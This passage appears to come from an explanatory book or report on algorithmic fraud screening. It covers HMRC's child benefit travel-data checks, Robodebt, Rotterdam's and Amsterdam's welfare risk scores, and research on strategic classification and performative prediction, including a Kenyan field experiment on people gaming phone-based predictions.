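A single estimate from Adaptive Bin Sampling could easily be wrong by 30%. Auditing the returns with the highest predictions, plus some random ones, found almost the same amount of money. That method's estimates, which came from the model's predictions for every return, were usually closer to the truth despite their bias. An agency that wanted only a good guess for one year might prefer it. Henderson and colleagues reject it for many public uses because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. An unbiased estimate varies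 less with more audits, and its errors tend to cancel out over several years, but a biased model can be wrong in the same direction every year.

The test was also easier than the real task, because the IRS has to choose from about 150 million returns and its ordinary audits are less thorough. Henderson and colleagues, three of whom worked at the IRS, say the agency is using this and related research to improve how it selects audits.

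## Benefit fraud checks in Britain and Amsterdam

A benefit check can harm an honest person more than a tax audit does, because it can stop money that a family is living on. Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped child benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel data suggested that they had moved abroad. About 14,400 of them turned out to be entitled to the money. Amsterdam took much more care over Smart Check, a score meant to pick out welfare applications for investigation, but abandoned it after a trial on real applicants.

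### From a flight booking to "has emigrated"

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom. But HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so a parent who moves abroad without saying so can go on receiving the money for years. In 2021 HMRC began asking the Home Office, the interior ministry, whether travel data could help find these parents. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes the method they settled on, which relied on a chain of inferences:

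1. An airline sends the Home Office a passenger's details before a flight leaves Britain, so the passenger has probably left.
2. The data show no flight back for at least 12 weeks, so the passenger is probably still away.
3. The passenger's details match those of someone who claims child benefit.
4. A claimant who has been away that long may have moved abroad.
5. A claimant who has moved abroad is probably no longer eligible.

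The first inference fails when someone books a flight and doesn't take it. Sharna Vincent and her family had to cancel a trip to Portugal in October 2023 because of a serious illness. HMRC's letter came two years later, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*.

The second fails when the data miss the return journey. *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted* recounts how The Detail, a news site in Northern Ireland, first exposed the problem through families who had flown out of Belfast and come back through Dublin. They had crossed the land border by road, which leaves no passenger record. The data also left out ferries, the Channel Tunnel and even some return flights. Simon Pilbrow flew both ways through Heathrow for a five-day holiday in Vienna, and HMRC told him it had no record of his return, according to The Detail's *HMRC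 ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*.

The later inferences are sometimes wrong too. Some travel records belonged to someone other than the claimant, and some people who live abroad, such as government employees on a foreign posting, can still claim.

The Home Office's border records are better evidence of who has entered the country, but they are not on the systems it uses to share data. Nobody collects border-control records of people leaving.

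### What the pilot checked and the rollout dropped

HMRC knew about many of these weaknesses. The Home Office had advised it that travel data could not establish where someone lived, and a minister later described the data as a "starting point" (Tomlinson (2025), in *Child Benefit*). In a 2024 pilot on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, HMRC therefore added a check of its own Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which contain the wages employers report. If a claimant seemed to have kept a job in Britain, HMRC took no further action. Otherwise it stopped the payments and asked for proof of residence.

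The table gives the National Audit Office's comparison of the pilot with the first full rollout, as of April 2026.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Cleared in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
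| Timing of the PAYE check | Before payments stopped | After payments stopped |

HMRC had planned to run the rollout with staff experienced in compliance work, but they weren't available in time. It considered the PAYE check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. Operational staff, analysts and policy staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025, without formally assessing the risks. They also introduced a 14-page form with more than 70 questions for anyone who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area.

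The rollout also accidentally looked for absences over the previous five years, instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Because of the longer period, the checks flagged some parents for supposed absences before their child was born.

Dropping the PAYE check doesn't explain the whole difference in results. If HMRC had removed those 5,327 claimants beforehand, it would have stopped payments to about 18,500 people, and 49% of them would have been ineligible, compared with 61% in the pilot. HMRC thinks the rollout's figure was lower because it later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents. Older travel records may also have contributed.

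Even with the PAYE check, 39% of the people whose payments HMRC stopped in the pilot were eligible. The check used a job in Britain as another proxy for living there, so it couldn't confirm the residence of parents who were self-employed or looked after their children full time.

### Counting the families who lost payments wrongly

In January 2026 newspapers reported that HMRC had wrongly stopped payments to 17,048 families, found about 1,100 ineligible and still had more than 5,500 cases to resolve. John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, gave these figures to the Treasury Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026). HMRC has since revised them, and a letter from Marks (2026) to the committee gives the latest count.

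| Date of count | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,600 |
| End of December 2025, revised | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The first count wrongly included cases that HMRC had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises an earlier letter from Marks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* gives a much lower figure of "over 8000", which seems to leave out people who also lost their payments but whom the PAYE check later cleared.

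The number of people found ineligible rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February. HMRC ends payments to claimants who don't reply, and Marks had told the committee that the people in the open cases had not responded and so were "deemed to have left the country". The published figures don't show how many of the 9,300 never replied, but the timing suggests that it was most of them.

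If a parent doesn't respond when HMRC stops their payments, that is fairly good evidence that they have left Britain. A parent who still lives there has a strong reason to call HMRC, whereas one who has moved to Spain may never see the letter. But a parent who has moved to another British town may not see it either. The National Audit Office found that, as of April 2026, HMRC had reopened 507 cases because the claimant asked it to reconsider. The number found ineligible fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July.

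The count of eligible families could also be too high. After HMRC began accepting confirmation by telephone, someone who had emigrated could have kept the benefit by saying she hadn't.

### HMRC's defence and its changes

Marks apologised for removing the PAYE check but defended the use of travel data. He said the exercise had protected about £60 million of public money and that HMRC does not end anyone's entitlement by automated decision (Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025)). HMRC had expected the exercise to affect fewer than 1% of claimants, and thought this better than making every family reconfirm its eligibility.

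The comparison with checking everyone is reasonable. The point about automation is weaker, because staff who see only the travel record can't tell a cancelled holiday from a move abroad. In the busiest week, HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries and stopped the payments in each case.

The £60 million comes to about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or roughly three years of payments to an average family, so it probably includes money that HMRC expects it would otherwise have paid in later years. That estimate is plausible for a benefit that can run unchecked until a child is 16, but it is not money recovered.

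HMRC also pointed to the low number of complaints and to its compensation bill of £3,200, shared among 51 people. Neither is a good measure of the harm, because claimants in the exercise made more than 22,500 calls that HMRC answered, and HMRC compensated only people who could show financial loss or distress. The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reports that MPs on the Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach "cavalier", and that their chair, Meg Hillier, said HMRC had made a "costly error" by dropping key checks.

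HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of October 2025 and started again in March 2026 with a different process:

- Staff check PAYE records before contacting anyone.
- Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC stops their payments.
- The travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel.
- HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and parents whose child was born after the absence.
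- Claimants send two kinds of evidence instead of four, and can do so online.

The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reported continuing concern about the accuracy of the travel data. By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new cases and closed about 650, with almost half of the closed cases involving ineligible claimants. This share can't yet be compared with the first rollout's 39%, because it changes as cases close. During that rollout it rose from 8% in December to 41% in February.

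Marks now expects the programme to save less than the £350 million originally forecast over five years. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering a longer search period again, this time with safeguards for parents whose absence came before their claim.

### Averaged income in Australia's Robodebt

HMRC's travel records were often incomplete, but a proxy can fail even when the records are accurate. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's debt-recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, compared people's annual income in tax records with the fortnightly earnings they had reported to the welfare agency. If the two didn't match and the person didn't provide payslips, the agency divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, loses his job and claims benefits for the next six.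 His annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight for which he truthfully reported no earnings. In 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone, and it later refunded or cancelled debts for more than 400,000 people. Like HMRC, it had required people to disprove what it inferred from its own data, in some cases with payslips that were several years old.

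### The Dutch childcare scandal and Rotterdam's score

Amsterdam developed Smart Check after a national scandal. For years the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority had chosen claims for closer checks using a model that treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch data protection regulator found this discriminatory in 2020, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

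From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score people who were already on welfare and help choose whom to investigate. The model was trained on about 12,700 past investigations and had 315 inputs, including age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' remarks about a person's appearance. Journalists from *WIRED* and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and published their analysis in 2023. They found that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

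Rotterdam's label didn't distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. People who struggle with Dutch may well make more mistakes on forms. A model could predict those mistakes correctly and still predict fraud poorly.

### How past investigations distort a label

Past investigations are a convenient source of labels because a city already has the files and a trained employee has reached a conclusion in each one. But the labels are selective, since they cover only the cases staff investigated, and the damage this causes depends on how staff chose and handled those cases.

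Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, including 50 whose claims contain an error. The city investigates 400 people in group A and 100 in group B.

| How the city builds its records | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random and finds every error | 5% | 5% |
| The same, but counts everyone it didn't investigate as honest | 2% | 0.5% |
| Picks at random, but finds 90% of errors in A and 50% in B | 4.5% | 2.5% |
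| Picks at random in A, but investigates B only after a strong tip | 5% | 30% |

The first row shows that investigating one group four times as often does not in itself distort the model's risk estimates. The data in the other rows would distort them, even though the groups are identical. If 30 of the 100 tips in the last row were right, group B looks six times as risky because investigators opened a case there only when they had good evidence. So if a city has targeted a group unfairly, a model trained on its files may overstate or understate that group's risk.

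### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

The fullest public account of Smart Check is a joint investigation that *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published in June 2025. Amsterdam's caseworkers already sent doubtful welfare applications to investigators. The city hoped a model would flag fewer applications, and that a larger share of those flagged would turn out to have something wrong.

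Amsterdam's data scientists trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations of people on welfare. The investigators' conclusions served as the labels, and the model learned which details of the original application tended to go with a finding of wrongdoing.

The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous applications for benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out nationality, sex and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. Staff could therefore see how much each feature, such as the number of addresses, had added to an applicant's score.

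The team left nationality out of the first version, but their tests showed that it still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. Other features can carry some of the same information. For example, recent immigrants may have moved house more often.

The team responded by reweighting the training data, giving less weight to people with a non-Western migration background and more to others. One common form of reweighting makes the rate of wrongdoing equal across groups. Suppose the files cover 1,000 people from each group, and investigators found wrongdoing by 600 in the first and 400 in the second. Counting each of the 600 as five sixths and each of the 400 as one and a quarter gives both groups a weighted total of 500. Similar weights bring the number of people cleared to 500 in each group. In the weighted data, someone's background no longer helps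 to predict the outcome, so features correlated with it are less useful to the model.

After reweighting, the model was about equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in tests. But the tests relied on the same investigators' conclusions to determine which flags were wrong. If investigators had wrongly accused 50 immigrants of hiding income and the model flagged all 50, the tests would have counted those flags as correct.

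### What happened in the live pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam ran almost 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. It also didn't lead to fewer, better-chosen investigations, which was the reason the city had built it. The journalists' own analysis found a further bias against applicants with children, which the city's documents hadn't mentioned.

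One likely reason is that the model was trained on data about people staff had already selected for investigation, but in the pilot it scored ordinary applicants. Weights that balance errors in the first group may not balance them in the second.

Some of the new bias could also have been due to chance. Suppose the model flagged 160 of the 1,600 applications and half of the flags were wrong. If men and women applied in equal numbers and faced the same risk of a wrong flag, the 80 mistakes would still split 48 to 32 or more unevenly about 9% of the time. A pilot this small could show that the city lacked good evidence of fairness, but it was a weak test of whether the model was unfair to any particular group.

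The city decided this was not good enough. Paul de Koning, a consultant who ran the pilot, said the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council he was ending the pilot.

### Could better labels have saved Smart Check?

De Koning and others on the team thought the city had stopped too soon and wanted about another year to test and refine the model. They had a point, since caseworkers went back to using their own judgement to choose which applicants to check, and they can be biased too. A model's errors are at least easier to measure, because it applies the same rule to everyone and can score old applications again.

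Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that a model built from past investigations would reproduce the biases in them. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to predict more fraud in that group.

This objection is stronger than the case for another year of refinement. More tuning on the same 3,400 files could have evened out the recorded errors, but it couldn't have shown which records were wrong. For that, the city would have needed new labels. It could have had two investigators judge the same file independently, recorded fraud separately from honest mistakes, and chosen some applications for investigation at random, as tax authorities do for some audits.

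That would have been slow and intrusive. If 5% of applications had something wrong with them, 2,000 random investigations would find about 100 examples, fewer than the 148 laundering cases that proved too few for the Norwegian insurer's software to learn from on their own. The other 1,900 applicants would have gone through an investigation although nothing was wrong with their applications. Past investigations alone are therefore a poor basis for a score, but a city could get a sound label if it were willing to accept the delay and put applicants through these investigations.

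Better labels would not satisfy everyone. The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on welfare, opposed Smart Check. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate whom the city consulted, asked why it didn't use an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. His question would still apply if Smart Check had made no mistakes, because it is about which problem the city chose to work on. The city could answer that it has to check applications anyway and that a good score would mean fewer needless investigations, but the pilot produced no evidence that Smart Check would reduce them.

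### Error, unequal error and the burden of proof

A benefit office can make fewer mistakes, spread them more evenly or make each one less harmful, but doing one doesn't guarantee the others. Amsterdam used reweighting to try to spread mistakes more evenly, which would not have made an investigation any easier for the person facing it.

HMRC's figures for Northern Ireland show how a national average can hide a much higher error rate in one region. Of the 826 claimants there whose payments HMRC stopped, 744 (90%) were eligible, compared with about 60% in the rest of the country. Not stopping those 826 claimants' payments would have made a great difference to parents there, but it would have reduced the national share of stopped claimants who were eligible only from 61% to 60%.

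Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably looked at only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which might have been too few to reveal the problem. But if the error rate was close to 90%, about 126 of those 140 people were eligible, and anyone who had looked at Northern Ireland separately would probably have noticed.

How much an error harms the person flagged depends on who bears the burden of proof. In the first rollout, HMRC stopped payments and gave claimants a month to send return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from their doctor. Someone who had cancelled her holiday had no return ticket to send. About 1,600 of the families who turned out to be eligible still had no confirmation at the end of December, at least two months after their payments stopped.

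Because HMRC decided to keep paying for a month while claimants reply, an eligible parent who answers in time loses no money, even though the travel data is no more accurate. People who have emigrated also receive the extra month's payment. Paying it to 9,300 families of average size would have cost about £1.6 million, less than 3% of what HMRC says the first rollout saved.

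## Classifiers designed to withstand gaming

Banks and government agencies usually set a screening rule and then find out how people respond to it. Computer scientists have tried to predict the response first and choose the rule to suit it, an approach they call strategic classification. It can keep offenders out, but it often places some burden on honest people, and the designer has to know how hard it is to fake each sign the rule uses.

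### A rule that expects people to respond

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the example of a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do better, so a model would give weight to that number. Parents who know this can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game:

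1. The designer publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features.
2. Each person sees the rule and can change her features, at a cost.
3. She changes them if being accepted is worth more to her than the cheapest change that would get her accepted.
4. The designer tries to accept the people who deserved it on their original features and reject the rest.

Suppose a bank gives each new customer a legitimacy score from 0 to 100, and customers whose true score is 50 or more are legitimate. Passing is worth 10 to a customer, and each point costs 1 to fake. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 50, a fraudster whose true score is 43 will spend 7 to gain 10. Everyone with a true score of at least 40 passes, assuming that people who would only break even also fake their scores.

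The bank can correct this by publishing a cutoff of 60. Customers who really score 50 or more can still reach it, and nobody else can. Every decision is then right, even though the published cutoff is ten points above the true threshold.

### What honest people pay

A legitimate customer who scores 55 used to pass without doing anything. With a cutoff of 60, she must spend 5 to look more legitimate than she is, perhaps by moving money between accounts or paying an accountant to produce extra documents. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) uses a similar example, with a true cutoff of 50 and a published cutoff of 52, and counts what deserving people spend to pass as a cost of the rule.

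This cost depends on how far the bank moves the cutoff. The table assumes 1,000 customers spread evenly across the scores, so ten fall within each point.

| Published rule | Fraudsters who pass | Legitimate customers who fail | Total cost to legitimate customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Cutoff of 55 | 50 | 0 | 125 |
| Cutoff of 60 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Chance of passing rises from 0% at 44 to 100% at 56 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

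Moving the cutoff halfway, to 55, stops half of the fraudsters for a quarter of the cost, because fewer honest people have to pay and each pays less. The bank has little reason to stop short of 60, since its customers bear these costs, but it might do so if it cared about them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) similarly note in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that a firm may be content with a rule that makes everyone spend effort on gaming, while someone concerned with social welfare might not be.

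In the last row, a lottery replaces the cutoff. Each faked point raises a customer's chance of passing by about 8 percentage points, which is worth 0.83 to her but costs 1, so nobody fakes anything, and the bank makes only 30 mistakes. But the bank would have to tell 15 legitimate customers that they lost a draw, and a fraudster who can apply again under another name will eventually win one. Repeated attempts are less of a problem for random airport searches, because an attacker who is selected may be caught with a weapon.

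### When the designer doesn't know the costs

The model assumes that the designer knows how hard it is for people to change their features, and that people can see the rule and respond to it rationally.

The assumption about costs is the hardest for a bank to meet, because fraudsters and honest customers may face very different ones. Suppose a practised fraudster can fake a point for 0.50, while an ordinary customer has to spend 2. With a cutoff of 60, fraudsters who score as low as 40 pass, while honest customers below 55 fail. To keep every fraudster out, the bank would need a cutoff just above 70, which would also reject honest customers who score less than about 65, so no single cutoff is right for both groups. If everyone could fake equally well, gaming would shift all the scores together and the bank could adjust for it.

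A rough estimate of how hard it is for people to change each behaviour may still be much better than none. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a standard rule that ignored gaming had an average squared error of 3,961 once people responded to it. A rule based on the true difficulty of changing each behaviour had an error of 1.9. When the researchers assumed that gaming was twice as hard as it really was, and ignored how changing one behaviour can make another easier to change, the error was 10.8. They chose the simulation to show how badly standard methods can fail, so the gap would often be smaller.

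Finding the best rule can also be hard when the designer knows the costs. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for cases where each set of features has its own price, as with books. For costs in general, they proved that no efficient method can reliably get close to the best rule unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a rule that no small change would improve is hard in general. These hardness results concern the worst cases and don't prevent a bank from choosing a good cutoff for a single score.

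Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed only that their estimate of how much effort gaming would take spammers was roughly correct. They simulated the gaming, and their classifier did better than a standard one even when the gaming was slight.

### A field test in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports an experiment in Nairobi that seems to be the first test on people who were really trying to game a rule. The experiment imitated lending apps in Kenya, which use people's phone use to predict whether they will repay. The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they paid people according to predictions of their income, intelligence and other characteristics.

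They recruited 1,557 adults, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of how they used their phones. The experiment had three stages:

1. In some weeks, the payment didn't depend on phone use, so the researchers could record people's normal behaviour.
2. In other weeks, the app paid people to change one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Their response showed how hard that behaviour was to fake.
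3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use looked like that of, say, a high earner. The researchers chose at random whether a person faced a standard rule or one that allowed for gaming, and whether she could see it.

Some behaviours were much easier to change than others. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. People also differed in their ability to game, with participants at the 90th percentile finding it about twice as easy as those at the 10th.

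The second rule used these results. If a behaviour earns β cents per action and changing it by d actions costs ½cd² cents, a person gains most by changing it by β/c actions. The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent, and c for texts was 0.035, so a typical person would gain most by sending about 11 fewer texts a week. The rule that allowed for gaming deducted only 0.107 cents, so the same person would gain most by sending about three fewer. Both rules gave most weight to outgoing calls, which are harder to fake.

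The table shows how far the app's payments typically were from what it would have paid had it known people's real characteristics.

| | People couldn't see the rule | People could see the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule that allowed for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues report a 9.3% increase for their own rule, which allows for gaming, but this compares it with the hidden standard rule. Compared with the hidden version of their own rule, the increase was about 11%. When people could see the rules, the rule that allowed for gaming had 11% less error than the standard rule.

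This is good evidence that the method can help, but the rules were poor predictors to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in people's incomes, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. The rules used at most three behaviours so people could understand them on a small screen. The model also greatly overestimated the harm from gaming, predicting an error of $7.78 for the published standard rule when the actual error was $4.64. One possible reason is that the app never paid more than 1,000 shillings, which limited what people could gain.

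A bank would struggle to repeat the second stage, since launderers won't volunteer for an experiment that measures how hard it is for them to change their behaviour. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report in their online appendix that they tried asking people hypothetical questions instead. For income, their model predicts that a published rule based on the answers would have an error of $3.64, compared with $3.59 for one based on the experiment and $3.88 for the standard rule. For intelligence, the answers brought no improvement. Launderers won't answer a survey either, but investigators or former offenders might be able to guess which behaviours are easy to change.

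### When people guess wrong or copy each other

The experiment also shows that people don't always respond as the theory assumes. Participants who couldn't see the rule often misjudged it. Across all the predictions, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when people could see it. Many of these estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from no change. On average, people trying to look like high earners without seeing the rule sent more texts, though the rule rewarded sending fewer.

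Wrong guesses about how a classifier works can do harm. If honest bank customers believe that large deposits look suspicious and start to split them, they will look more like launderers than before. A classifier designed on the assumption that everyone games it perfectly would then misclassify them.

But people can learn how to game a rule from others. Björkegren and colleagues (in the 2020 version) found more than 50,000 websites and 3,000 YouTube videos containing the phrase "hack your credit score". In the model, each person makes her own calculation, but a method that works can spread quickly among people who don't know why it works. A bank that measures how well individuals can game a rule in its first week may therefore underestimate how many will do so a year later. The researchers in Kenya tried to allow for this by using focus groups to find the most effective tricks and discussing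 them with every participant.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

Most organisations deal with gaming by retraining their models on recent data, but those data already reflect people's response to the previous model. Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that a prediction changes the outcome it is meant to predict. The term also covers other effects, such as police finding more crime in areas they patrol because of a model's predictions.

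Suppose the bank with the legitimacy score publishes a cutoff of 50, later learns which customers were fraudsters, and retrains. Customers who showed a score of exactly 50 had true scores between 40 and 50, so nearly all of them were fraudsters, and the new cutoff is 51. People then fake scores of 51, and the bank raises the cutoff again. This stops at 55, because customers who show exactly 55 have true scores between 45 and 55. Half of them are legitimate, so rejecting them would no longer reduce errors in the data.

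The bank's model is now stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data its own use produces, but 50 fraudsters still pass. A cutoff of 60 would keep them all out. Retraining doesn't find that cutoff because each new model is fitted as if people's current scores wouldn't change. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes stable models from optimal ones and gives conditions under which the two are close.

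Retraining may also never settle. Suppose a bank looks for deposits near the size launderers typically make, and launderers respond by depositing $12,000 minus half that size. If the bank starts at $10,000, launderers move to $7,000. The bank retrains to look for $7,000, so launderers move to $8,500. After the next retraining they move to $7,750, and the swings keep shrinking until both sides settle at $8,000. If launderers moved by more than a dollar for every dollar the bank moved, each swing would be larger than the last.

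The general result has the same form. Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where:

- ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model.
- γ is how sharply the model's error rises as it moves away from the best fit.
- β is how quickly the slope of that error can change when the model or the data change.

In the deposit example, if the bank minimises the squared error, γ/β is 1, so the response has to be less than a dollar for each dollar. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's conditions fails. A simple pass-or-fail cutoff doesn't meet the conditions, because the number of errors changes in jumps. A review of the field, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), adds that an error curve with a single valley isn't enough if its bottom is too flat.

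Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which retraining fails. The standard rule gave a weight of 3.01 to a behaviour that was easy to fake. After people faked it, the retrained rule gave it almost no weight. People then stopped faking it, and the next rule raised the weight to 3.01 again. The rules were still alternating after 1,000 rounds. Each had an error below 2 on the data it was trained on, but over 1,000 once people responded to it. The rule that allowed for gaming had an error of about 7 in both cases. In the 2020 version, retraining on all past data instead of just the latest round brought the error close to the best possible, but only after many rounds.

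Hardt (2026) gives a more optimistic result in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He assumes that some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, such as the real quality of a product whose sales also depend on its ranking on a website. He proves that retraining then converges towards this stable part, even if the model's influence is far larger. The proof requires a form of retraining that limits the size of the model's weights.

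This could help a bank whose officers tend to report whichever customers the software flags. If the officers also use some of their own judgement, retraining could recover it. But the result concerns the stable part of the label, which may not be whether the customer committed a crime. If officers consistently report customers to protect the bank, retraining could converge on that habit.

### Features that are hard to fake

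A designer can also avoid the problem by choosing features that offenders can't change without giving up the crime. A launderer can deposit $7,000 instead of $9,500 and keep laundering, but the owner of a mule account can't stop passing on stolen money and still be useful to the criminals who send it. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to his malicious website would defeat the message's purpose.

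A designer can't identify features of this kind from past data alone. Suppose that launderers own 8% of accounts with deposits just under $10,000 and 8% of accounts that send on strangers' money within an hour. Training a model on these accounts gives the bank no basis for preferring one sign to the other. To choose between them, the bank has to know what launderers would do if the sign started to count against them, and whether they would launder less as a result. These are causal questions because they concern the effects of a change.

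An experiment can partly answer these questions. A bank could tell customers at randomly chosen branches that it checks any account that forwards money within an hour of receiving it. If fewer accounts at those branches then did so, but just as many fraud victims reported paying into accounts there, criminals were avoiding the check without reducing their fraud. If the number of victims also fell, the check had reduced fraud or moved it to other branches. The Kenyan experiment could show only whether people changed their behaviour, because sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer.

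Sometimes a designer wants people to change their behaviour in response to a classifier. Björkegren and colleagues (2020) mention an exam that leads students to study, which raises their knowledge as well as their scores, so the exam remains a good measure. A tax office that checks for missing receipts may lead honest businesses to keep better records. A rule that treated every such change as gaming would penalise people for doing what the office wanted. Podimata (2025), in an overview of the field, also stresses that different kinds of adaptation have different implications for the decision maker.

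Using only features that are impossible to fake would be too strict. Björkegren and colleagues point out that this treats every feature as either effortless or impossible to change, when most can be changed with some difficulty. The number of calls people made was a useful sign in Kenya even though people could make more calls. A designer can keep some of the information in easily changed features by giving them less weight.

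### Ranking actors by how much they game

Another approach is to leave the rule unchanged and look for whoever games it most. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., NeurIPS 2024) presents a method for doing this. Its main example is American health insurance, where the government pays private insurers more for patients with more diagnoses. An insurer can therefore profit by illegally reporting illnesses that patients don't have. This practice, known as upcoding, costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year.

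An insurer that reports many illnesses may simply have sicker patients. Suppose that 5% of insurer A's patients have diabetes but it reports that 10% do, while 12% of insurer B's patients have diabetes and it reports about 14%. Auditors who knew only the reported rates would start with B, even though A exaggerates more.

Chang and colleagues show that calculating exactly how willing an insurer is to game the system requires knowing how many of its patients are really ill. Without that information, one can still rank insurers by comparing what each would have reported about the same patients. In the example, insurer B would have reported diabetes in only about 7% of insurer A's patients. The method estimates this figure from B's reports on patients of similar age and medical history.

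They tested the method on artificial data with 20 actors and counted five of them as the worst offenders. When the actors had very different patients, auditing the seven that the method ranked highest found 86% of the worst offenders. A standard method that looks for unusual records found 52%, and picking seven at random would find 35%. When all the actors had similar patients, the new method did no better than the standard one. The artificial data also met all of the new method's assumptions.

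The test on real data was much less convincing. Data from private insurers are not widely available, so Chang and colleagues used data on 37,893 people covered by Medicare, the public insurance for Americans aged 65 and over. They ranked states by how often each state's doctors diagnosed diabetes in similar patients. Nobody knows the true ranking, so they compared theirs with 104 facts about each state's health care. Four of the five facts most positively associated with a high ranking were about the share of for-profit providers, which earlier research had linked to upcoding.

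However, only one of those five correlations was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Among 104 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce two or three positive correlations at least that strong. The study therefore provides very little evidence that the method found real gaming. States also don't decide what to report, and doctors in some states may diagnose more diabetes because they test for it more carefully.

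Chang and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences could explain their results, and warn that powerful organisations could use such rankings to accuse people who can't easily defend themselves. They suggest running the method alongside existing audits for a time without acting on its results. The method suits insurers, tax preparers and money transfer agents, which each handle many cases that an auditor can compare, but it would be little use against a launderer with one account.

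### Keeping the rule secret

Most banks and agencies keep their rules secret instead of designing them for publication. The Kenyan results suggest that secrecy works, at least for a while. When the standard rule was hidden, its error was only slightly higher than when nobody had a reason to game it ($3.78 compared with $3.66). But each challenge lasted only a week, and the most anyone could win was about $10.

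When people have more time and more money is at stake, they can learn a secret rule from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to learn which patterns of phone use led a lender to approve a loan. He then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Airline passengers can test screening rules in a similar way by taking trial flights. A bank can check whether transactions are piling up just below a secret limit, but this only detects the problem after people have learned the limit.

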